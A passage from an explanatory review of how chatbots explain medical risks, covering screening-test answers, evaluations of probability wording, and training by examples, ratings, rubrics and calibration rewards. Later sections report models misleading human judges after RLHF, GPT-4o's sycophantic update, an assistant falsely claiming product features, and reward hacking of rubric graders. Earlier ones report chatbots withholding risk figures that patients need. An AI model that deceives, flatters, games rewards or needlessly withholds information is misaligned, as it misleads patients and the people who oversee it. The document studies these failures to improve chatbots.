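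A user may also ask the chatbot not to discuss their chances and to explain only what happens at the next appointment. The chatbot can then leave out the figure without deceiving the user, but adding "there is nothing to worry about" would be deceptive because 8 of the 103 people with a positive result have the infection.

### A specification for the screening question

Suppose a user writes that a screening test came back positive and that the leaflet gives a detection rate of 80%, and asks how likely it is that they have the infection. They don't mention symptoms or contact with an infected person. The chatbot has the clinic's figures, including a base rate of 100 in 1,000 for people whose partner is infected. These requirements apply the rules above to that question:

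1. The first two sentences give the chance of infection after a positive result. Any figure from 7 to 9 in 100 passes.
2. The answer makes clear that this figure is for people who test positive in this screening programme.
3. It explains that the leaflet's 80% is the share of infected people whom the test detects.
4. It gives the true and false positives as counts from one imagined group.
5. It warns that symptoms or close contact with an infected person would raise the chance, and asks whether either applies.
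6. It tells the user to take the clinic's second test.
7. Every statement is accurate after rounding, and the answer labels any assumed figure as an assumption.
8. The answer is no longer than 150 words.
9. After reading it, at least three quarters of test readers put the chance between 5 and 12 in 100, know that most positive results are false alarms, and say that the chance would be higher if the user's partner were infected. This holds separately for readers with weaker and stronger number skills, and in each group the share is higher than among similar people who read only the leaflet.

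A marker can check the first eight by reading the answer, but the ninth requires testing with people. The word limit and the three-quarters threshold are judgement calls, and a developer should set them before seeing any results.

This answer fails, although every sentence in it is true:

> Your test came back positive. This test detects 80% of infections, and fewer than 10% of people without the infection get a false alarm. A positive result means you are about eight times as likely to have the infection as you were before the test. Like any test, it can miss infections, so a negative result would not have ruled out the infection completely. It is important to take this result seriously and to go back for the second test.

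The answer meets the requirements on accuracy, length and the second test, but none of the others. "Eight times as likely" gives only a relative risk, which a patient can't convert into an absolute one without knowing that the base rate is 1%. The false-alarm rate of under 10% sounds small because the answer leaves out how many uninfected people it applies to. The only weakness of the test that the answer explains at any length is missed infections. A patient who read this answer could reasonably conclude that they are probably infected.

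This one meets the first eight requirements:

> Most people who test positive in this screening programme don't have the infection. About 8 in 100 do. Imagine 1,000 people who come for screening, 10 of whom have it. The test comes back positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990, so 8 of the 103 people who test positive have the infection. The 80% in your leaflet is the share of infected people the test detects, not your chance of being infected. Your chance could be much higher if you have symptoms or have been close to someone with the infection. If your partner has it, for example, it's nearly 50 in 100. Does either apply to you? Whatever your answer, the second test the clinic offers is worth taking, because two results usually show more than one does.

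Whether the answer meets the ninth requirement depends on what readers believe after reading it. If many of them still say "80%", repeating the leaflet's figure may be part of the cause, and the developer would have to revise the third requirement as well as the answer.

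## How well chatbots explain risks now

A chatbot can fail the person with the positive screening result in three ways. It can give the wrong number for the chance of infection, such as the test's 80% sensitivity. It can word the right number badly, for instance by calling an 8% chance "possible", which people on average take to mean about 40%. Or it can withhold the number and suggest asking a doctor. Withholding is sometimes right, as when nobody knows the base rate, but here the clinic has the figures.

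The three failures compound. Suppose a chatbot withholds the number in a share w of its answers, gets it wrong in a share e of the rest, and words a share b of the correct numbers badly. The share of answers that work is then

(1 − w) × (1 − e) × (1 − b)

If each of the three failures independently affects 20% of answers, only 51% of answers avoid all three. Developers also need to know which failure is most common, because improving a chatbot's arithmetic won't help much if it rarely gives a number. Most published evaluations measure one of the three failures or combine them in a single score. The newest model in the evaluations below is GPT-5.5, and nobody appears to have repeated them on the models of late 2026.

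### What people get when they ask

Rebitschek and colleagues, whose marking scheme for chatbots came up earlier, ran the broadest test of explanations. In June and July 2024 they sent 36 prompts about mammograms and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer to three models that were then free to the German public: GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, for a total of 2,160 responses. The prompts covered six things a person needs to know before deciding about screening, and they varied in how much the user seemed to know. On test results, for example, a user who seemed to know little asked what a positive result means, one who seemed to know more asked for the positive predictive value, and one who seemed to know the most supplied figures to reason from.

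Raters scored the answers with two instruments, without knowing which model or prompt had produced each one. MAPPinfo allows up to two points per criterion, for a maximum of 38, and covers most of what makes a good brochure, such as the natural course of the illness, the options, neutral language, references and conflicts of interest. The newer ebmNucleus has a maximum of 27 points and focuses on the facts that inform a decision. Central items, such as the numbers for benefits and harms or the meaning of a test result, are worth up to three points, and less important ones are worth one.

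The chatbots gave better answers to better-informed prompts, especially on ebmNucleus. Even with the best prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half the maximum, and Mistral's chatbot scored only somewhat higher, so users' poor questions were only part of the problem.

In October 2024 the researchers had 300 British adults write their own questions about breast or prostate cancer screening. Each person used one of the same three models and could send up to four prompts. A typical prompt was seven words. Without help, people got answers that scored about 6.5 out of 38 points (17%) on MAPPinfo and 3.5 out of 27 (13%) on ebmNucleus. People with more education and more experience of chatbots got better answers, but those who often used chatbots for health information got worse ones once the analysis adjusted for the other differences.

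About half of the participants also saw a one-sentence reminder, the OARS rule, which told them to find out their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely ("steady") these were. Their prompts grew from an average of 7.3 words to 8.2, and the answers they received improved on both instruments. The gain was modest, with the reminder accounting for about 5% of the variation in MAPPinfo scores and 4% in ebmNucleus scores, and the answers stayed far below the standard. Someone could also follow the rule and still never ask what a positive result means.

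The 13% probably understates how well the chatbots did. The instructions asked people to find out about screening in general, so a reply could reasonably describe several kinds of test and lose points for saying little about each. Rebitschek and colleagues estimate that this affected 18 of the 27 points on ebmNucleus, but only 8 of the 38 on MAPPinfo. A total score also can't separate the three failures, since an answer loses points both for leaving out the number of false alarms and for getting it wrong. The researchers scored the texts but didn't test what the 300 people believed after reading them.

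### When the chatbot gives no number

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) measured how often chatbots gave no number when simulated patients asked what words such as "rare" or "common" meant for a medical risk. In March 2025, they put 800 questions to each of four chatbots, in the style of a patient with no training in writing prompts. ChatGPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0%, Grok 2.0 in 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%.

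The chatbots were more likely to withhold numbers when the patient sounded anxious, which multiplied the odds by 4.6, or when the illness was serious, which multiplied them by 3.3. Because these factors apply to odds, a chatbot that withheld the number from half of its calm users would withhold it from about 82% of anxious ones. Anxious patients also received answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read. Some of them may have preferred reassurance to a percentage, but a chatbot can find out by asking whether they want the figure.

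In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues added an instruction that required a single probability, and the same four models gave one. A line of instructions was therefore enough to get numbers from these models, which had otherwise withheld them.

### Turning words into numbers

Those forced answers had a different problem, because they often disagreed with the official meaning of the words. European rules define "common" and similar terms for side effects, as described earlier, but patients read them quite differently. This table compares both with the chatbots' answers to calm questions about mild conditions:

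| Word | Average lay reading | Official range | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10.0% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 0.1% to 1% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Common | 58.7% | 1% to 10% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Very common | 60.1% | 10% or more | 64.8% | 41.8% and 80.0% |

Jackson and colleagues concluded that the chatbots' estimates were closer to those of lay readers than to the regulator's definitions. This is true of "rare" if the figures are compared as ratios, since the chatbots' 4.2% is a little under half the lay figure and 42 times the official maximum. It isn't true of every answer, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet put "common" at 16.5%, much closer to the official ceiling of 10% than to the lay average. But a patient who asked Gemini 2.0 about a "common" side effect that affects 2 in 100 people could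 have received a figure of about 65%. For 33 of the 40 combinations of a word and a chatbot, the estimate changed significantly when the patient sounded anxious or had a more serious condition, although neither changes what the word means on a leaflet.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested newer models without a medical setting. It gave 11 expressions of probability to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared their replies with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. The human average for "possible" is a poor guide, because some people take the word to mean almost no chance and others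 about half.

For the remaining words, the models generally gave somewhat higher numbers than people did. When a model describes a risk as "unlikely", the word may therefore stand for a higher probability than the reader assumes, which would make a warning about side effects too reassuring. Petridis and colleagues suspected that this gap is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. But the difference averaged only about 2 percentage points, was of borderline statistical significance, and was no longer significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

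The same researchers tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by an average of 4.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5's differed by 6.6. Four smaller models did worse than a program that always answers 50, which would be off by 25 points on average. Even the best result is coarse for clinical risks. These averages cover the whole scale from 0 to 100, but an error of 4.5 points would turn 8% into 3.5% or 12.5%, and it would be 45 times as large as the risk of a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000.

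The measured gap between models and people depends partly on which people the researchers choose. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people. Of 17 expressions, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 and GPT-4 on 12. Summarising this work for a general audience, Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when its reader takes it to mean 65%. Jackson's comparison shows no such gap, with 72% for people and 69% for the four chatbots. The 72% comes from the group's earlier meta-analysis of how people interpret such words in health, so it is the better guide for medical questions.

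A chatbot may also use these words to describe its confidence in its own answer, as in "this is probably the right way to read your result", rather than the patient's risk, as in "you probably don't have the infection". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the first use in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, mostly on mathematics, science and medical exam questions. The models often used a word like "possible" for answers they were much more certain of than a person using that word would be. The study didn't measure how well chatbots describe risks, but a reader who meets both uses in one reply has to work out which is which.

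None of this research supports replacing a known number with a word. The research matters most when a user asks what a word from a doctor or a leaflet means. If the word comes from a European leaflet, the chatbot should give the official range. But if a doctor said "unlikely", the chatbot can only say that people use the word differently and suggest asking the doctor for a figure.

### Describing how uncertain a risk is

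Two houses can have the same estimated flood risk of 26% even if one estimate comes from a detailed survey and the other from a rough map. A faithful explanation has to convey both the risk and how well supported the estimate is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could convey both.

One study gave a language model simulated forecasts from another computer model. Each forecast was a list of 100 probabilities, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, clustered either tightly or loosely around a central value. The language model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The events included floods, cancer and a severe drug reaction, as well as low-stakes cases such as restaurant recommendations.

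The score for each task ran from 0 to 1. A model did well if it used stronger phrases for higher numbers, and it lost marks for phrases it never used. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for certainty. The next best likelihood score was 0.78, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same forecast, so asking it again would not have exposed its weakness on certainty.

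The researchers then gave the models the central value and a measure of how tightly the forecast clustered, so they no longer had to work these out from the list, but scores did not improve. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the models struggle with choosing the words, not with the statistics. GPT-5.4 had little difficulty with either when describing likelihood. Its phrases were an average of 8 percentage points from the middle of the ranges that experts assign to them, while the weaker models in that comparison were off by 24 to 41 points.

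The 0.37 depends partly on the scoring method. When the researchers scored certainty by the actual spread of each forecast, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57. The penalty for unused phrases also lowers scores considerably. In its logarithmic form, a model that ordered every forecast correctly but used only three of the seven phrases could score at most 0.56. The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations of no more than about 7 percentage points, so calling them all "somewhat certain" would not be unreasonable. The result shows that GPT-5.4 barely changed its wording as forecasts became more precise, which is a narrower failing than being unable to express uncertainty.

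The models also had to choose from fixed lists. A chatbot that writes freely could give a range instead, as in the earlier flood example, but this experiment did not test whether the models would do that.

### Claims without a number

Many summaries of medical research contain sentences like "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." This leaves out how large the risk was, how much it fell and in whom. Linguists call such a statement a generic, because it makes a claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". Readers may not notice that the numbers are missing, because the sentence sounds complete.

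In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) gave 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees, and 50 separate runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic (an unquantified present-tense statement), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The people and models rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers thought the generics applied less widely, while both models rated them as applying more widely. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics' credibility about one point higher than laypeople did, a much larger difference than any between the human groups.

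The researchers also described an imaginary treatment with a medium-sized effect and asked people and chatbots which of four sentences reported it best. Among the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second version 52% of the time, once explaining that it was "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. None of the four sentences contained a number, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT-5 would have preferred one that gave the number of patients who benefited. The results suggest that a developer who simply asks a model for plain language may get sweeping claims.

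### Percentages where counts would help

Natural frequencies make a conditional risk easier to follow, but models may not use them unless asked. In *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations*, Araya (2025) tested three reasoning models in February 2025 on a puzzle for schoolchildren. A girl has left a card in one of three books, and 90% of the time it is in the book next to the cat. The cat lies 20% of the time when the card is next to it and 10% of the time otherwise. The cat says that the card is not next to it.

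Counting makes the answer fairly easy to see. Out of 100 occasions, the card is next to the cat on 90, and on 18 of those the cat falsely says it is elsewhere. On the other 10 occasions, the cat truthfully says the card is elsewhere 9 times. The cat therefore says the card is elsewhere 27 times, and the card is next to the cat on 18 of those, or 67%.

With no hint about method, none of the models counted cases. DeepSeek R1 solved the puzzle with Bayes' rule, o3-mini wrongly trusted the cat, and Gemini Flash 2.0 picked the right book in one run and the wrong one in another, with faulty reasoning both times. Araya then told them to use natural frequencies. This time o3-mini solved the puzzle twice, first with Bayes' rule and then with counts, finding 180 cases out of 270. Gemini started from 100 occasions but did not finish the count. DeepSeek switched between formats for more than 7,000 words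 and arrived at 50%, which was wrong, but it still named the right book. Checking only its final choice would have missed the error.

When asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old, with coloured blocks for the cases, only o3-mini finished with a short, correct one. Gemini counted the 18 lies but left out the 9 truthful denials, which a child needs to see why the answer is 18 out of 27. DeepSeek coloured the blocks incorrectly, then counted them correctly.

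This evidence is weak. Araya ran each prompt only once or twice, and the puzzle also required the models to work out from coordinates which book was nearest the cat. Much of what he analysed was the models' working, which they had not written for a reader. The newer reasoning models described earlier calculate conditional risks far more reliably, so DeepSeek's 50% is a poor guide to how well current models do the arithmetic. That reliability does not show whether they use counts without being told to, but the o3-mini result at least suggests that telling a model to use them can work.

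### Expert ratings of answers about radiation

Medical imaging is one of the few areas where researchers have repeatedly tested chatbots on questions about a specific danger. Their findings are more favorable than those of Rebitschek and colleagues, largely because they judged the answers by an easier standard. In *Evaluating the role of large language models in supporting patient education*, two radiologists wrote 90 questions that patients might ask before a CT scan, an MRI scan or an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o answered each question five times. Radiologists rated the medical accuracy and clarity of the answers, and medical physicists rated their technical accuracy. Both groups preferred the GPT-4 models to GPT-3.5. But the models struggled when a good answer depended on the patient's circumstances, and radiologists rated the GPT-4 models'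 answers lower when the questions were about more complex examinations.

*Comparison of Multiple State-of-the-Art Large Language Models for Patient Education* reports that four models, among them ChatGPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, generally did well on questions about CT and MRI, including those about risks and complications. It also assessed misleading answers separately, because avoiding them matters more to patients than getting a perfect reply.

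A rater can find an answer accurate and clear even if it gives no figure for the risk. *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* notes that experts had rated ChatGPT's answers on radiation about as highly as those of institutions. But on CT scans for children, the US National Cancer Institute gives a lifetime risk of about one cancer for every 10,000 scans, while ChatGPT-3.5 called the risk "relatively small" and gave no figure. Both statements are true, but a parent needs the figure to compare the scan with other dangers.

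Gutowski, Carrion and Badawy wrote in *Talking risk* (April 2026) that no study had yet evaluated whether language models could communicate radiation risks effectively to consumers. They overlooked the ratings by experts and patients, but their claim is fair if "effectively" means that people come to understand the risk correctly, because ratings of accuracy, clarity or satisfaction don't measure that.

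### Risks with more than one step

ChatGPT-3.5 also wrote that repeated scans during childhood can add to the risk, but again gave no figure. A parent whose child has had five scans would need one. If each scan adds a risk of about 1 in 10,000, five add about 5 in 10,000, though the true figure depends on the child's age and the dose. This is one of the simplest cumulative risks, but no evaluation appears to have scored whether chatbots explain it.

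The gap extends beyond radiation risks. Jackson, Petridis, Cerda-Mardini and their colleagues all tested one probability at a time. The screening questions and the cat puzzle involve conditional risk, but each includes only one piece of evidence, either a test result or a statement. There seems to be no published score for how well a chatbot explains what two positive tests mean, the risk of a flood over thirty years, or the risk of a power cut followed by a generator failure.

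*BayesBench* (2026) tests how models revise their own estimates as evidence accumulates. *BayesPath* (2026), a paper on computer analysis of tissue samples, cites earlier work in which models departed from the correct probabilities and stopped updating too early. But Filbry and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were almost exact after up to six experimental results. Differences in the models or the tasks may explain the disagreement. Such studies can show whether a model's numbers are correct, but not whether it explains them well.

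An evaluation of explanations would have to distinguish several kinds of failure, as the clinic's second test shows. Suppose a user with two positive results asks a chatbot for the chance of infection, and the two tests' errors are known to be independent. The correct answer is about 40%. A reply of "about 8%" is wrong because it ignores the second test, and "about 64%" is wrong because it comes from multiplying the probability instead of the odds. "Your odds are now 640 to 990" is correct but badly worded for most patients. "A second positive makes infection more likely, so please talk to your doctor" leaves out the number. A rater giving one overall mark for accuracy might well score that last reply above the one stated in odds, because it is easy to read and contains nothing false.

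## Training on examples, ratings and checklists

Adding one line to the prompt made some chatbots give a number or count cases, but whoever writes the prompt has to foresee every kind of question. Training can change what a model does by default, but the developer needs a signal of which answers are good. Several such signals can be obtained from the text alone, without asking readers what they believe after reading it. Example answers take the least work. Ratings need people, checklists need experts and a second model to do the marking, and calibration rewards need thousands of questions with known answers. None of the training results below comes from explanations of compound risk.

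### Example answers from event trees

A program can generate as many risk questions as a developer wants, along with their correct answers. It picks a structure for a probability tree, such as one test, two tests that share a source of error, or a danger that recurs each year. It then draws a probability for each branch from a realistic range and calculates the answer. Suppose it draws a base rate of 2% for an infection, and a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% for the test. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have the infection and 18 of them test positive, as do 49 of the other 980. So 18 of the 67 people who test positive, or 27%, have the infection. One language model turns the tree into a user's question, and another, which is also given the tree, writes the answer.

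The writing model can leave a labelled gap for each number, which the program fills from the tree. Every figure will then be correct, but the wording can still attach it to the wrong group, as in "27% of infected people test positive". To catch this, another model reads the finished answer without seeing the tree and lists which event and which group each number describes. The program compares the list with the tree and discards the answer if they don't match. The developer trains the chatbot to imitate the remaining answers.

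The collection should include questions that look alike but need different answers. The same test result could belong to someone from the screening programme in one question and to someone with an infected partner in another. The program should delete a branch from some questions, so that a good answer asks for the missing fact or gives a range. Without this variety, the chatbot may only learn a template. If every example follows 1,000 people, it will probably also use 1,000 people for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, which gives an expected count of 0.1 patients.

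Examples work well for teaching a chatbot habits, such as stating the total first. They can't teach it which of two accurate answers readers understand better unless the developer already knows.

The nearest tested method trains models to match their wording to their confidence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used short factual questions, such as who directed a film. A model that answers the same question ten times may give several different names and sound sure of each. The researchers defined the model's confidence in a claim, C, as the share of its sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Decisiveness, D, is how certain the wording sounds on the same scale from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

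1 − average of |D − C|

across its claims. To score a whole model, they averaged within bands of confidence and then across the bands. A perfect match scores 1, and wording that has nothing to do with confidence scores 0.5.

To build the training data, Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. They estimated the confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it, so nobody had to supply the correct answers. They then looked up a phrase for that confidence in a table based on how people interpret such phrases, and another model rewrote the sentence to include it. For example, a claim with 60% confidence became "likely" and one with 85% became "very likely". The method first splits longer answers into separate claims, but nearly all of the answers in this data made only one.

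One of the models, OLMo2 13B, scored 0.52 before training and 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty. After training it scored 0.78, and it did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Generating the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half hours on one processor, so a small team could do this.

The method matches wording to the model's own confidence, so a model that gives the same wrong name every time will sound certain of it. Event trees would remove this weakness for risks, because the program has the true probability. But the table of phrases would be dangerous in a clinic, because it translates any confidence up to 10% as "impossible". A patient with an 8% chance of infection would read that infection was impossible. The examples for a risk chatbot should therefore keep the number.

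### What ratings reward

Developers usually use ratings to train the chatbot through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the ratings. Ratings can teach qualities that are hard to define, such as a kind tone towards a frightened patient, but an answer can please people without informing them.

*Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams* reports ratings from 328 patients in hospital waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each patient read two answers to one of five questions about radiation, one from an institution's website and one from ChatGPT-3.5, without knowing which was which. On seven-point scales, patients rated ChatGPT's answers 0.70 points higher for satisfaction, 0.65 for trust, 0.51 for reassurance and 0.27 for ease of understanding. The study did not test whether patients understood the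 answers or whether the answers were accurate.

A chatbot trained on these ratings could have learned to leave out risk figures and give advice that conflicts with guidelines. In answer to a question about the effects of radiation from X-ray-guided procedures, the institution gave a 1 in 10,000 risk of skin injury, while ChatGPT listed six possible effects, including infertility, without a figure for any of them. ChatGPT's answer scored 5.6 for satisfaction and the institution's 4.7. On whether mothers need to stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast, the institution cited guidelines that consider the contrast safe for mother and baby, while ChatGPT said that the usual advice is to stop for a short time. Patients gave ChatGPT's answer 5.3 for trust and the institution's 4.2.

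The patients may have preferred ChatGPT's answers for their detail and warmth rather than for their lack of numbers. ChatGPT's answers were usually longer, and many comments called the institutions' answers superficial or impersonal. On the one question where the institution wrote in a similarly warm and detailed style, satisfaction hardly differed. A chatbot could probably keep the figures and still please its readers, but a reward based on ratings alone would not favor keeping them.

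An early experiment seemed to show that such training teaches models to persuade people of wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then asked people to check the models' answers under time pressure. People approved more of the trained models' answers, although these were barely more accurate. In one version of a reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

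Later work has cast doubt on this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training had cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories, so the trained model could learn to sound right with little chance of learning to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the task with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human judges, and accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

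The faulty experiment is still a useful warning, because patients who rate an explanation of their test result often have the same limitation as that reward model. They usually don't know the base rate or the false-positive rate, so they can judge only how convincing the explanation sounds. Raters who can see the event tree should judge explanations more accurately.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o released in April 2025 flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward. Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good ratings from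 users persuaded the company to launch it.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for user satisfaction affects factual claims. They had a small model, Llama-3-8b, act as a shopping assistant and say whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, in 21% of cases before the training and 85% afterwards it claimed the product had it. When the information showed the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 12% to 68%. The model's internal estimates of what was true worsened much less than its claims did.

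The researchers chose situations in which the false answer was more pleasing, and newer models may behave better. But a worried patient whose base rate is unknown creates a similar situation, because "You're probably fine" would please the patient and nothing in the question contradicts it.

Ratings are safer if a program first checks each answer's numbers against the event tree. The developer can then show raters two answers that both pass and ask which is kinder or easier to follow. This prevents the reward from favouring a comforting but false figure, though it can still favour an answer that hides the true figure near the end.

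### Turning a checklist into a reward

A rubric divides the judgment of an answer into separate criteria, each worth a number of points. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric can also list faults, and an answer earns points by avoiding them.

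Medicine has some of the largest rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by 262 doctors from 60 countries. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria, and the grading model, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. At least three doctors worked on each conversation's rubric for its successor, *HealthBench Professional*. This newer test covers questions from clinicians, so it is a poor guide to what laypeople need. Its scores are adjusted for length, according to LLM Reference. The adjustment matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion.

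A short rubric for the screening question could turn some of the earlier requirements into points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the chance of infection after a positive result as 7 to 9 in 100 | 5 |
| Explains that the leaflet's 80% is the share of infected people the test detects | 3 |
| Gives the true and false positives as counts from one group | 3 |
| Says that symptoms or close contact raise the chance | 2 |
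| Recommends the second test | 2 |

This answer earns all 15 points:

> The 80% in your leaflet is the test's detection rate. In a group of 1,000 people, 10 would have the infection and the test would find 8 of them. It is good at picking up infections, so a positive result is worth taking seriously. But 95 of the 990 people without the infection would also test positive. Infection is more likely if you have symptoms or have been in close contact with an infected person, which people often don't notice. It's best to take the second test as soon as you can. In this programme, about 8 in 100 people who test positive have the infection, though your own risk may be much higher.

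Many patients would finish this answer still believing they are probably infected. The figure they need comes last, under a technical name, and the same sentence gives them a reason to ignore it. A reply consisting only of "About 8 in 100 people who test positive in this programme have the infection" would leave them better informed, but it earns just 5 points.

The developer could add points for avoiding three faults: giving other figures before the chance of infection (5 points), using an unexplained technical term for it (4) and running over 150 words (3). The confusing answer would then earn 18 points out of 27, and the one-sentence reply 17. It would be better to make the most important criterion a requirement, so that an answer earns nothing unless its first two sentences give the chance of infection in plain words. A model could still follow a good opening with confusing text that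 the rubric doesn't cover.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in practice. They trained a small model on medical questions, using rubrics and a strong grading model. Three leading models then compared its answers from before and after training. They preferred the later answers on 86% of questions when they used the rubrics, but the earlier answers on 78% when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by almost three.

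A likely reason is that about 90% of the points in these rubrics were for things an answer should contain, and few were for errors or padding. The figure for HealthBench was 76%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would solve the problem.

Weak grading models give more undeserved credit. When GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits early in the medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion.

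The screening rubric is open to this error because an answer might give the 8 true positives and leave out the 95 false ones. If the criterion were split in two, the model could earn points for the true positives alone, which would repeat the mistake in the leaflet. A program that checks for both numbers would be more reliable, and the event tree supplies them.

Researchers are working on defences against reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a grading model known biases to see when the model in training began to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice, but this can't supply a criterion that nobody thought to write. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training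 starts.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If a model earns the same reward for a lucky guess as for an answer it has good reason to give, it learns to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had their model state its confidence, q, from 0 to 1 with each answer. They set the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being correct. If that chance is p, the average reward simplifies to

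p² − (q − p)²

The second part is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. The first part grows with p, so the model still benefits from choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, the model earns 0.09 on average when it states 30% confidence and −0.40 when it claims to be certain.

Not every proper scoring rule would work. With a logarithmic rule, the model could score higher by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it than by giving an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right.

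Damani and colleagues tested the reward on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured the gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The average gap was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Part of the benefit carried over to six other sets of questions, where the average gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

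A patient's symptoms often have several possible explanations. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to a list of K answers, each with its own confidence:

reward = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

The model earns a point for each correct answer and loses the average squared error of its confidences. On medical cases with three diagnoses each, the gap between confidence and accuracy for the first diagnosis was 0.01, compared with 0.16 for a model trained to list diagnoses without this penalty. The first diagnosis was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give only one.

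The method worked less well on hard trivia questions. The three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A chatbot that divides 100% among three causes of a symptom makes the same error when a fourth is possible.

These rewards concern the model's confidence in its answer, but the patient wants to know the chance of infection. With an event tree, the developer could score the model's estimate of that chance directly. The program would draw an imaginary patient from the tree and calculate the estimate's Brier score. The true risk, 8%, would earn the best score on average, but the penalty for underestimating a small risk would be tiny. Saying 80% would worsen the average score by 0.52 points, while saying 1% would worsen it by only 0.005. As the program already has the true risk, it could instead check how many times too high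 or too low the estimate is.

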